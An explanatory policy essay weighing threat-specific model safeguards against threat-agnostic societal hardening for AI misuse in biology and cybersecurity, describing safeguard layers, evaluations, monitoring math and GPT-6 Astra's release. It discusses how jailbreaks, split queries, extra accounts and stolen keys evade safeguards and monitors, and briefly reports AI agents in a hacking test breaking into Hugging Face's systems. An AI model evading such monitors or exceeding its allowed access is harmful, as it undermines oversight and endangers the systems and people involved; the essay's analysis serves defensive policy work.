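# Threat-Agnostic Defenses versus Threat-Specific Evaluations for AI-Enabled Catastrophic Misuse

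## What the two strategies are

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. Some researchers, companies and governments fear rare, extreme cases, such as an attacker causing an epidemic or a long blackout that they could not have caused without a capable model. They disagree about where to stop such attacks. In one strategy, blocking, the model's developer tests it for listed dangerous capabilities. If the results are worrying, the developer trains the model to refuse, filters its inputs and outputs, or restricts who may use it. The other strategy, hardening, makes the people, buildings, software and institutions that might be attacked harder to damage and quicker to recover, regardless of who attacks or what tool they use.

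A hypothetical case shows where each strategy acts. A man with some laboratory training decides to start an epidemic and asks a chatbot about the parts he does not understand. He then has to get materials and equipment, and persist through many failed attempts. If he gets that far, he releases a pathogen in a crowded building. Some people there fall ill and infect others. Hospitals notice the outbreak, health authorities trace contacts and distribute whatever drugs or vaccines exist, and eventually the outbreak ends.

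Blocking acts at the step where the man asks a model for help. It relies on safeguards, which are measures in or around a model that stop it from helping with harm. Examples include refusal training, account monitoring, and classifiers (programs that read each exchange and flag the dangerous ones). If the safeguards hold, the man reaches the acquisition step knowing no more than he could have learned in a library. Hardening acts mostly from the release onward. Cleaner air in the building reduces the number of first infections, and early detection reduces the number that follow. Acquisition falls between the request and the release, and doesn't clearly belong to either strategy.

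A story like this, written down with its attacker, its steps and the points where AI would help, is called a threat model. The help that matters is uplift, which is how much more the attacker achieves with AI than with the tools otherwise available. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company manages severe risks, has three tiers for biological and chemical weapons. The second is meaningful help to a novice in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Popular chatbots did not yet exist then, so the comparison includes the combined effect of many small improvements, even if each is negligible on its own.

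### Catastrophic misuse and its three domains

Misuse is catastrophic if a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. This threshold comes from the same framework, which OpenAI (2026) published in May to show how it meets new Californian and European rules. OpenAI calls risks of this size "systemic risk". California's SB 53 has nearly the same threshold but also counts serious injuries, according to a summary by the law firm Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

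Fifty deaths is a low threshold compared with the one in the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's older and partly voluntary rulebook. That version counted harm as "severe" only if thousands of people died or were gravely injured, or if economic damage reached hundreds of billions of dollars. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the rulebook in August 2026, so the higher threshold may not last. The difference matters for choosing defenses because an attack that kills sixty people and one that kills sixty million are both catastrophic by the lower standard, but what protects against the first may do very little about the second.

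Most of the argument concerns three domains, including biology and cybersecurity. In biology, people worry that a model could help someone make and release a pathogen or toxin, with a pandemic as the worst case. In cybersecurity, they worry that a model could find and exploit software flaws faster than anyone can repair them, including those in the systems that run hospitals or power grids.

The third domain is influence operations, which are coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or an election. They fit the definition poorly because they seldom have a death toll, or even a single incident to which deaths could be attributed. The scenarios that Goodwin lists from SB 53 do not include them, but the European Union's code of practice does. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reports that the code requires providers to always assess the potential for "harmful manipulation",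 alongside weapons, cyber offense and loss of control. OpenAI also covers influence operations, but it calls its approach exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release suits most of these risks better than testing before release.

### Changing the model or changing the world

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) divides responses to AI risk by where they act on a chain of five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a way that could do harm, an initial harm follows, and that harm has a wider impact. Capability-modifying interventions act on the first two steps. A company might decline to build a capability, train the model to refuse harmful requests, release it in stages, or offer it only through its own servers so that it can cut off customers who break the rules. Adaptation covers everything that reduces the damage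 at later steps, "holding fixed which AI capabilities are created and how they diffuse". *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay by one of the paper's authors, compares capability modification to cutting carbon emissions and adaptation to building flood defences.

Adaptation has three forms, one for each remaining step. Bernardi and colleagues explain them with spear phishing, fraudulent email written for a particular target. In their example, a criminal uses a general-purpose model to automate such emails to an arms manufacturer's staff. The initial harm occurs when an email gets the criminal into the company's files. The impact comes later, when the criminal sells the files to a state that uses them to copy a weapon or learn its weaknesses.

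Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive. For example, the company can make its staff's names and contact details hard to find. Punishment also counts as avoidance, even though it comes after the crime, because it can deter people who are still deciding whether to try. Defense is meant to make the emails fail once they arrive, through staff training, automatic warnings, and a rule that only a few employees can open the most sensitive files, and then only with a colleague's approval. Remedy is meant to limit the harm after the criminal gets in. The company might have planted false documents among the real ones beforehand. The government might make it less tempting for engineers to work for the foreign buyer, who could seldom build the thing from documents alone.

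These measures are attractive mainly because they don't require anyone to know whether a model wrote the emails or, if so, which one.

### Two distinctions that people run together

Bernardi and colleagues distinguish capability modification from adaptation by whether a measure acts inside or outside the model. This differs from the distinction between blocking and hardening, because the case for hardening usually also rests on the claim that it works against attacks nobody foresaw. Adaptation, as they define it, need not do so. They write that planning it "begins with a threat model", and a measure designed around one threat model may be useless against another.

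The second distinction, between specific and agnostic measures, comes from biodefense and predates the worry about chatbots. *Beyond the List* (Leiser, Hobbs and colleagues, 2021) describes how American biodefense policy and research center on lists of priority agents, mostly pathogens and toxins that past weapons programs used or that have already caused dangerous outbreaks. These lists cannot include a truly novel pathogen. Leiser and colleagues propose adding tests that look for patterns in the patient's bodily response that predict the course of an infection, whatever caused it. *Computational and Systems Biology Advances to Enable Bioagent Agnostic Signatures*, a later paper on the same idea, gives the example of the virus behind COVID-19, which was on no list before the outbreak, though scientists had warned about coronaviruses. Leiser and colleagues would still keep the lists, since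 many drugs work against only one agent and somebody has to decide which drugs to develop.

A threat-agnostic defense is a measure that reduces harm from a whole class of attacks, even if no one knows in advance which attack will come. Combining this distinction with the first gives four kinds of measure.

| | Inside: the model and the service around it | Outside: the rest of society |
|---|---|---|
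| **Threat-specific** | Training a model to refuse requests about biological weapons | A stockpile of smallpox vaccine |
| **Threat-agnostic** | Vetting the people who open accounts | Cleaning indoor air |

Blocking as companies mostly practice it belongs in the upper left cell, and hardening in its strict sense belongs in the lower right. The other two cells show why the two distinctions need to be kept separate. A smallpox vaccine stockpile would still work if every AI safeguard failed, but only against smallpox and its close relatives. Account vetting can keep out a dangerous customer whether the plan involves a virus or a power station, but only if the customer needs an account. An open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, doesn't require an account, and whoever downloads it can train it to stop refusing requests. Defenses in the left column therefore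 depend on the attacker needing a model that somebody still controls, while those in the top row depend on somebody having thought of the attack.

Defenses can be more or less threat-agnostic. Clean air helps protect against many airborne germs, but not against contaminated food or malware. Evaluations also vary in how many threats they cover. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* recommends testing biological models for capabilities instead of focusing on named pathogens. A test of whether a model can help make a pathogen more transmissible covers more threats than a test about one virus, but it is still a test for a listed danger.

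DNA synthesis screening fits none of the four cells neatly. Companies that make DNA to order check the sequence against known dangerous ones and check who is buying. This happens outside the model and applies even to customers who have never used a chatbot. Yet it denies an attacker the means to attack, as a refusal does. The sequence check depends on knowing what is dangerous, but the customer check does not. Writers on resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand and recover from shocks, tend to count screening as a resilience measure. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, class it among measures that make a shock less likely or less severe before it occurs. In Bernardi and colleagues' scheme it would be avoidance. These labels don't determine how well screening works, which is a question for biology.

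### What an evaluation does

A threat-specific evaluation tests whether a model can help with one named kind of attack. Developers use the result to decide which safeguards the model needs. The evaluation doesn't block attacks by itself, so it is an odd counterpart to threat-agnostic defenses.

Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs tests whose scores serve as a proxy for real danger. It sets in advance the scores that suggest a model may have reached a higher risk tier. Experts then investigate further. If OpenAI judges that too much risk would remain with its safeguards in place, it withholds the model until it has added more. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI concluded that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit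 them without a person guiding each step. The finding did not itself stop any attackers, but it committed OpenAI to stronger safeguards that might.

The same finding is useful to people who have nothing to do with the model, including those who think refusals won't prevent misuse. For example, people who maintain a hospital's software can learn from it roughly how good attackers may soon be. Bernardi and colleagues list dangerous-capability evaluations among the information that adaptation needs, and they point to American research agencies that funded better infrastructure defenses before AI tools for finding software flaws had spread.

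The main compromise between the two strategies starts with nonproliferation, which means keeping a dangerous capability out of most hands by controlling models, weights and chips. That seldom works for long. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced ones, depending on the capability. The time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability is called the adaptation buffer, and the second part of the compromise is to use this time to harden defenses. One way is trusted access, which gives vetted defenders capabilities that the public cannot yet have. It suits dual-use capabilities, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, such as finding flaws in software. Who gets such a capability first can change its offense-defense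 balance, meaning whether it helps attackers or defenders more.

### Expected harm

A simple formula puts all these measures on one scale. For a given kind of attack over a given period:

expected harm = attempts × chance the attacker gets the means × chance defenses fail × size of harm

or, in symbols,

*H* = *N* × *p* × *q* × *S*

Each factor is conditional on the earlier ones, so *q* is the chance that defenses fail against an attacker who already has the means, and *S* is the average harm once they have failed. Blocking and DNA synthesis screening lower *p*, hardening lowers *q* and *S*, and a credible threat of prison lowers *N*.

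Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 people attempt an attack in a decade, 5% of them get the means (*p*), defenses fail half the time (*q*), and a successful attack kills 1,000 people. Expected harm is 20 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 1,000, or 500 deaths. Halving *p* through blocking or *q* through hardening reduces this to 250, and doing both reduces it to 125. The residual risk, the share of expected harm that remains after a defense is in place, is 50% with either measure and 25% with both. The second measure added prevents 125 expected deaths, compared with 250 if it were used alone, so each strategy prevents fewer deaths the better the other one works.

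Multiplying the factors oversimplifies the problem. The factor *p* covers every route to the means, so a company whose safeguards stop 90% of requests cuts *p* by less than 90% if the people it turns away can download another model. The factors are also linked. Refusals probably stop the least skilled attackers first, and those who remain are the most likely to get past other defenses, so *q* may rise as *p* falls. The true values are mostly unknown. For hardening, Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence in their safety report of how well most resilience measures work in an AI context.

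Total expected harm is the sum of this product over every kind of attack:

*H* = *N*₁*p*₁*q*₁*S*₁ + *N*₂*p*₂*q*₂*S*₂ + …

A threat-specific measure can greatly reduce the risk from one threat, while a threat-agnostic measure may reduce the risk from each threat only slightly but does so for many threats at once, including some that nobody has written down.

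## The case for blocking dangerous capabilities at the model

In the formula for expected harm, blocking lowers *p*, the chance that an attacker gets the means to attack. Its supporters claim this is the best factor to lower only for a short list of attacks, such as a deliberate pandemic, where one success would be a disaster and nobody could do much about it afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic have safety programs built around such a list.

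### Why act at the model

Only a few companies train the most capable models, and a safeguard on a company's own servers takes effect for all its customers at once. Hardening, by contrast, needs work from thousands of hospitals, landlords, utilities and software teams, most of which have other priorities. Blocking also takes resources, but a single company can provide them without persuading anyone else. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, estimates that one part of the company's automated search for ways around those safeguards took 200,000 GPU-hours.

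This advantage may not last. OpenAI thinks frontier cyber capability is unlikely to stay with a few American labs for long. Its *Preparedness Framework* also allows it to loosen its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that the overall risk would not meaningfully rise. The argument based on the small number of companies is therefore strongest for capabilities that only the newest models have.

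Prevention also becomes more valuable as the possible harm grows. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) cites an estimate that COVID-19 caused 7 to 13 million excess deaths. If a deliberate pandemic would kill 10 million people, lowering its probability by 0.1 percentage points would save 10,000 lives in expectation. Anthropic uses similar reasoning when it treats even a modest increase in this risk as a high priority.

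Attackers may also have an advantage in biology. Anthropic thinks that robust defenses are harder to build against biological and chemical weapons than against cyberattacks, and that an attack might come without early warning. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, whereas a new vaccine has to be developed, tested in trials and manufactured, then given to people one at a time. The attackers' advantage would be smaller if a threat-agnostic defense such as cleaner indoor air could prevent most infections.

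Finally, evaluations give warning that a model could help with an attack. Without them, people might find out only when an attack happens. In June 2025, OpenAI described the safeguards and extra testing it was preparing as its models approached its "High" threshold for biology. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cites this as an example of how the company intends the system to work.

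*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) extends the argument to governments. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. It compares highly capable AI to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, whose ingredients governments already try to keep from terrorists. Under its nonproliferation proposal, developers would protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, from theft and add safeguards against malicious customers. Governments would track advanced AI chips and stop smugglers. Controlling chips matters because a refusal by one company's model does not stop a group that can train its own.

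The comparison with weapons is weakest where it ignores that model weights, unlike enriched uranium, can be copied. A thief who steals the weights can give them to everyone, so one leak could undo years of control over that model. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at CSET, objects more broadly that dangerous capabilities get cheaper too quickly for nonproliferation to work.

### The misuse-use tradeoff

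Limits on a model also stop people from using it for good purposes. Anderljung and Hazell call this the misuse-use tradeoff in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*. Like Bernardi and colleagues, they describe a chain from capability to harm to its consequences. Measures near the start of the chain tend to be the bluntest. A company that stops its model from writing anything about violence will prevent some harmful text but also hinder novelists. By contrast, a social media company can remove a pornographic deepfake without affecting other uses of the image generator.

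Anderljung and Hazell therefore prefer the later measures when those are good enough. They think limits on capabilities are most warranted when the possible harm is especially large, when other measures are insufficient alone, or when a developer can restrict the capability without affecting many legitimate users. The case for limits gets stronger as more of these conditions hold.

Proponents of blocking accept some loss of legitimate use to prevent severe harms, because preventing a worse harm does more good but doesn't necessarily require blocking more legitimate use. Suppose a filter blocks 10,000 legitimate questions for every dangerous one. That would be absurd if it prevented one fake photograph, but it might be justified if it prevented an epidemic.

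The conditions fit biology better than cybersecurity. Few people need a chatbot's help with the most dangerous work on pathogens, but people who defend software need to do much of what attackers do. To find out whether a flaw is urgent, an engineer may have to write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. OpenAI reports that on its test of such requests, Astra completed 2.4% with its ordinary safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue, the company's trusted-access setting for defenders. Trusted access makes the tradeoff between blocking attackers and helping defenders less severe, but somebody has to decide who counts as a defender.

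Besides filters, Anderljung and Hazell suggest that developers sometimes keep high-risk models closed, because nobody can take back a model that the public has downloaded. In extreme cases, they think developers should not build the system at all. They also suggest that cloud companies check who is renting their computers.

### From threat model to release decision

OpenAI first decides which capabilities to track. A capability qualifies only if OpenAI can identify a plausible route from it to severe harm and measure progress along that route. The harm must be one that nobody could have caused in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of 2021. It must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. By 2025, three areas met these criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list that year, partly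 because it thought many of the risks needed solutions from society as a whole.

Each area's threat model leads to two capability thresholds. "High" means that the model makes an existing kind of attack significantly more likely or more damaging. "Critical" means that it makes a new kind of attack possible.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| **Biology and chemistry** | Helps a person with basic training create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the engineering of a threat without human help |
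| **Cybersecurity** | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the search for useful flaws and their exploitation | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such systems |
| **When safeguards must be in place** | Before release; security controls during development | During development as well as before release |

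Evaluators then estimate how much a determined attacker could get from the model. They use a version that rarely refuses and give it the best tools available. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound, since someone may later find a better way to use the model.

In one such test, Anthropic gave participants two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. Graders from the consulting firm Deloitte gave the first group an average score of 25% and the second 63%, or about 2.5 times as much. This was below the 2.8 times that Anthropic had set as its level of concern, and every participant still made critical errors. Anthropic nevertheless gave the model its stronger safeguards, because it could no longer rule out the need for them based on its overall evidence. Under this cautious rule, a model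 can receive stronger safeguards before anyone has shown that it is dangerous.

At OpenAI, the results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's own leaders. If the group decides that a model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report, on the safeguards. It covers each way the harm could happen, the measures against it, the evidence that they work, and the risk that remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or propose stronger safeguards or a more limited release. Outside experts can advise, but OpenAI's management makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

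### The safeguard layers

Anthropic designs its biological safeguards around the threat of a person or small group without expert skills trying to make a known weapon. It expects such a project to take months and to require asking the model dozens of questions over weeks. The company therefore worries most about universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on many different questions without making its answers much worse. It worries much less about an attacker who gets one useful answer and then loses access.

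Refusal training is the most basic layer of defense. Anthropic trains its models to refuse requests for help with biological and chemical weapons, but it doesn't rely on refusals alone for its most capable models. Universal jailbreaks that defeat refusals in most of today's models are easy to find online.

Real-time classifiers can stop an answer before the user gets the dangerous part, so an attacker has to get past both the model and the classifier.

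Offline monitoring happens after the conversation, when no customer is waiting, so it can use slower and more expensive classifiers. In principle, it can also show which jailbreaks people are using. Anthropic planned for this in 2025 but has since emphasized it less because the results were not actionable enough.

Some scientists need answers that the classifiers would block, so Anthropic vets these customers by hand and exempts them. One large life sciences company can have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other people have them. A separate product serves American officials with security clearances. Since November 2025, Anthropic has granted exemptions at large organizations to individual employees instead of the whole organization. Each exemption could also give an attacker a way in, because the attacker might steal the exempt customer's access key. Anthropic pays outside firms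 to search for leaked keys and for jailbreaks on sale.

Anthropic runs a bug bounty program to find flaws in its safeguards before attackers do. Participants try to get useful answers to eight dangerous biology questions, and a new universal jailbreak can earn up to $45,000. More than 100 people take part in a typical month. Fixing what they find has taken Anthropic longer than it hoped.

All the other layers depend on weight security, because someone who stole the weights could run the model without any safeguards. Anthropic believes its security would make theft difficult for most attackers, but it excludes sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers from this claim.

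Anthropic uses all these layers only for its stronger models. With all the layers in place, it calls the remaining risk "very low but not negligible". For older and smaller models, it relies mainly on refusal training and channels for reporting problems, because it thinks these models could give an attacker little help even without safeguards.

### Why refusals need not be perfect

Skilled users will sometimes get past refusals and classifiers. Supporters of blocking can reply that a long project gives the company many chances to notice. If a monitor catches each dangerous question with probability *c*, and the attacker needs to ask *n* of them, then

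chance of never being caught = (1 − *c*)ⁿ

Suppose the monitor catches only 5% of dangerous questions, and the plot needs 100 of them. The chance of the monitor missing all 100 is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If the company bans the user at the first detection and reports them to the police, even this weak monitor stops more than 99% of such plots.

The calculation assumes that each question is a fresh chance to catch the attacker. In practice, a disguise that gets past the monitor once may get past it every time. Quiet monitoring helps because an attacker who learns of a failure only through a ban can't keep adjusting after each failed attempt until something works. Bans do little if the attacker can open another account, so this defense works better when the company checks its customers' identities.

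The chance that someone gets through also grows with the number of groups that try. If 200 groups tried, about one would get through on average. False alarms are another problem. If the monitor flagged one innocent question in a thousand, a service with a million biology questions a day would have a thousand conversations to review daily.

The reply is different for cybercrime, because thousands of people already make a living from hacking, and the damage they do rises with the amount of work a model does for them. Blocking most of that work prevents much of the damage, even if the model still does some of it. This doesn't apply to a program that spreads by itself across the world's computers, because one failure to block it could be enough for a catastrophe.

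Blocking dangerous capabilities at the model can work even when refusals are imperfect, but only if someone acts on what monitoring finds. OpenAI uses account-level enforcement partly because an attacker can split a job into harmless-looking pieces across several sessions or accounts. When an account looks suspicious, OpenAI can watch it more closely, make the model refuse more of its requests, or ban it. Anthropic's experience is less encouraging, because this argument depends most on offline monitoring, which the company has given less emphasis.

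### The release of GPT-6 Astra

Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. The company was already dealing with a separate incident, in which AI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI responded to the break-in by pausing some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. People describing the delay can easily confuse this pause with the response to Astra's rating.

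On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. It restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of its weights, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. It also paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new security requirements.

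Under the stricter rule in its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI had committed in 2025 to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified what safeguards and security would be sufficient. It had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 some Astra training and evaluation continued under the new controls while the company was still planning to revise the framework. OpenAI could argue that it had specified the safeguards by putting them in place, but that is a weaker commitment than a standard written in advance, because outsiders can't compare what the company did with what it had promised.

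The delays were still substantial. On August 18, OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, was on hold, and many smaller jobs were waiting for better security. The large run resumed on August 28. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it was checking. It attributed the delays and extra computing to both the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra, so we can't tell how much the evaluation alone caused.

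By September 1 OpenAI had confirmed the Critical rating, after tests in which Astra broke into a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra's safeguards had to address both malicious users and harmful actions the model might take unprompted. For malicious users, OpenAI considered three catastrophic scenarios: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure such as industrial control systems, and a break-in at international financial systems, costing billions of dollars. OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks better. It also kept a system in which a fast classifier flags conversations about biology or hacking and a slower model decides whether to block the answer. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the safeguards, and OpenAI's management judged them sufficient.

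OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 27 days after the first public warning. It initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later. The evaluation had changed what the company did, which is what supporters of blocking want from an evaluation. But the warning gave everyone else, including hospitals, little time to prepare for the release. OpenAI also told customers that the new checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work by people defending their own systems.

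## The case for hardening society against whole classes of attack

In the formula for expected harm, hardening lowers *q*, the chance that defenses fail, and *S*, the damage if they do. Its supporters expect determined attackers to get capable models whatever developers do, so they want most of the protection at the targets of attack. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known version of this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the economy over decades while people stayed in control of them.

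Someone who expects AI to change the world much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor do can still agree with them about misuse. An attacker doesn't have to wait for companies to reorganize around a new technology, and they don't claim slow adoption offers any protection. Their case depends on the offense-defense balance, which they think society can shift toward defenders. They explain this in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. By their account, Thompson accepted their view of jobs in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) but thought AI's unpredictable risks could justify extraordinary limits on what companies may release.

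Narayanan and Kapoor call their goal resilience, which includes more than hardening. Some of the policies they propose, such as early warning systems and stronger defenses, are what they call "no regret" policies because they help however AI turns out. Others encourage competition and the release of open-weight models, so that defenders everywhere have good tools. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this second group could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. A reader can reject the second group and still support hardening measures, such as offline backups for hospitals.

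### A model can't see what its answer is for

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that whether a capability does harm depends on context, which the model often lacks. Their example is a phishing attack on a large company. The attacker's program scans social media for personal information and picks out people who have posted enough to make good targets. A model writes each of them a persuasive email using those details, and the program then uses the passwords it has collected to exploit the victims' accounts.

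The model that writes the email is given only one of these steps, and a marketing department might make the same request. The plan that turns the steps into fraud exists only in the attacker's code. Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in saying that none of the steps is inherently malicious. Few people have an innocent reason to log in with a stolen password, though the attacker doesn't need a model for that step.

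A little probability shows how far the argument reaches. For a filter that reads one request at a time,

odds that this request is malicious = odds for all requests of this kind × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the rate at which malicious users choose a given wording divided by the rate at which innocent users do. If a phisher asks for an email exactly as a marketer would, the ratio is 1, and a filter can't use the wording to distinguish them. The company can then only refuse everybody or nobody. If a million people ask for persuasive emails and 200 of them are phishers, refusing everybody turns away 4,999 honest customers for each phisher.

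Now suppose that 500 people ask for detailed help with making a dangerous virus spread more easily, and five of them mean harm. The filter still can't distinguish the attackers from the researchers, but refusing everyone turns away only 99 researchers for each attacker. The company can vet those researchers by hand, as Anthropic does. The context argument is therefore strong for phishing and much weaker for requests that have few innocent uses.

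A company could try to supply the missing context by letting a model look through a user's personal data to judge intent. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this breaks the security rule of giving each program only the access it needs and creates new ways to steal the data. They have a weaker answer to account monitoring. A company that sees one customer collect profiles and then write hundreds of personalized emails knows more than it could learn from any single request, although an attacker can divide the work among several providers.

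Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defenses against phishing to be email filters, browser warnings, operating systems that prevent unauthorized access, and staff training, all of which security teams developed against human scammers. Narayanan and Kapoor still see some use in training models to refuse, because it hinders casual attackers.

### One gate or many defenses

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nonproliferation depends on a single chokepoint. It fails if somebody steals a model's weights, if safety training stops working, or if an adversary learns to train its own model. It could also fail if a breakthrough made training much cheaper. Nuclear nonproliferation has needed inspectors, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Even then, governments could enforce it only because enriched uranium is so hard to get, and AI has no comparable physical bottleneck.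 If a society has relied on nonproliferation and neglected its other defenses, the damage will be greater when nonproliferation fails.

Companies can answer that they use several layers of safeguards, but one theft of the weights would remove nearly all of them together.

Several weak defenses can withstand a failure far better than one strong defense. Suppose a single gate stops 95% of attackers. If it fails, the share who get through rises from 5% to 100%. Now suppose attackers have to pass five defenses, each of which stops half of those who reach it. About 3% get past all five, and if one defense fails, about 6% get through.

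This comparison makes hardening look better than it is, because many of its defenses protect separate targets instead of backing each other up. A hospital's computer security protects mainly that hospital, and attackers can look for the weakest one. If 500 hospitals each have an independent 99% chance of resisting an attack, the probability that at least one is breached is over 99%. The benefit of separate defenses is that the other hospitals keep working, as long as the attack can't spread between them.

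After the attacks of September 11, 2001, scholars worried that firms would hesitate to protect themselves because danger could still reach them through less careful firms. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), RAND researcher Brian Jackson says he expects the same weakest-link problem with AI. Businesses could solve it by cooperating, or regional and national governments could take the lead.

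Concentrating AI use in a few models also means that one flaw can affect many products at once, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Narayanan and Kapoor add that under strict nonproliferation, only researchers at a few companies would have the deep access that safety research needs.

### Who bears the restrictions

Kapoor and Narayanan also object to nonproliferation because it limits people's freedom. In their reply to Thompson, they argue that a government intervention is more extraordinary when it acts on harms that are expected but haven't happened, restricts people who aren't directly responsible, and bypasses the normal process of government. An emergency order against releasing a dual-use model could do all three. It would burden the developer and its honest customers, while attackers could ignore the order and use another model.

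Kapoor and Narayanan object to some restrictions more than others. They consider voluntary testing before release a mild measure that could give defenders time, and they call export controls on chips modest. This is softer than their 2025 advice that policymakers should reject nonproliferation. They worry most about escalation, because as dangerous capabilities get cheaper, a government that wants to keep them scarce has to control more, starting with open-weight models and customers' access to hosted ones. They ask whether supporters would also restrict the movement of researchers between countries, and where the restrictions would stop. They expect similar demands with each new dual-use technology.

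The 2025 essay supports this with the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Narayanan and Kapoor put estimates of catastrophic AI risk in this category. Forecasters have no record of similar events and no precise model to work from, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Paying for better defenses is easier to justify because it doesn't restrict what anyone can build or publish.

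This argument applies more to laws than to voluntary company measures, such as OpenAI's limits on advanced cybersecurity work with Astra. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that Thompson was vague about which restrictions he wanted, and that they worked out for themselves what nonproliferation would require. They describe what strict enforcement might take, but most supporters of nonproliferation have asked for less.

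Hardening can also burden innocent people. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is among its most libertarian supporters. His essay *d/acc* (2025) argues for "defensive acceleration", or speeding up technologies that protect people without giving more power to central authorities. Yet one of its proposals would make owners liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. This would give owners a strong reason to secure their equipment, but it would also make victims of a break-in pay for the resulting damage.

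### Defenses that work whoever attacks

A hospital with offline backups can recover its files whether a criminal gang, a foreign government or a malfunctioning AI agent destroyed them. Jackson points out that most resilience measures work even when no one knows who caused an incident, whereas that uncertainty can delay other responses. The measures can also be useful if the feared AI attack never comes, since better biosecurity helps against natural disease. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes an attacker who combines a model with sensitive biological data, a case that controls on models could miss. Controls on physical supplies would still hinder that attacker.

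Narayanan and Kapoor go further and deny that bioterrorism is an AI risk, "any more than it is an internet risk". They reason that information about bioweapons is already online, and that restricting dangerous materials works against every bioterrorist. They are right about the defenses, but if AI lets many more people attempt an attack, or makes each attempt more skillful, a defense that was good enough before may no longer be.

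For biology, much of what these authors recommend restricts access to the means of attack, which isn't hardening in the strict sense. Kapoor and Narayanan want better screening of DNA orders, tracking of dangerous materials, and trusted experts who try to make dangerous compounds to find gaps in these controls. Eric Rescorla, a security engineer, reaches a similar conclusion in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026). Because sophisticated users can turn to open-weight models, Rescorla wants most defenses to be in the physical world, including limiting precursor materials and detecting attempts to buy them. Like refusals, these measures lower the chance that an attacker gets the means, but they apply at the supplier rather than the model.

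Buterin's plans are closer to hardening in the strict sense. *d/acc* includes a story about a pandemic in 2042. Air filters already installed in buildings slow the spread, and pocket air testers can detect the virus after a software update. Enough people wear masks or stay home when a test is positive for the outbreak to die out. The story describes a goal, and most of the equipment in it is far from widespread.

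Supporters of hardening and their critics disagree about how fast such equipment could spread. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin considers a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. He argues that if the strongest AI could cover the land with factories by 2030, the second-strongest could put sensors and filters in buildings. *Small models, big threats* (2026), by contrast, argues that using AI to design and release a bioweapon may be much easier than getting a vaccine to a whole population. Buterin's argument is strongest if the main obstacle is engineering, and weaker if landlords won't pay for the equipment or patients refuse vaccines.

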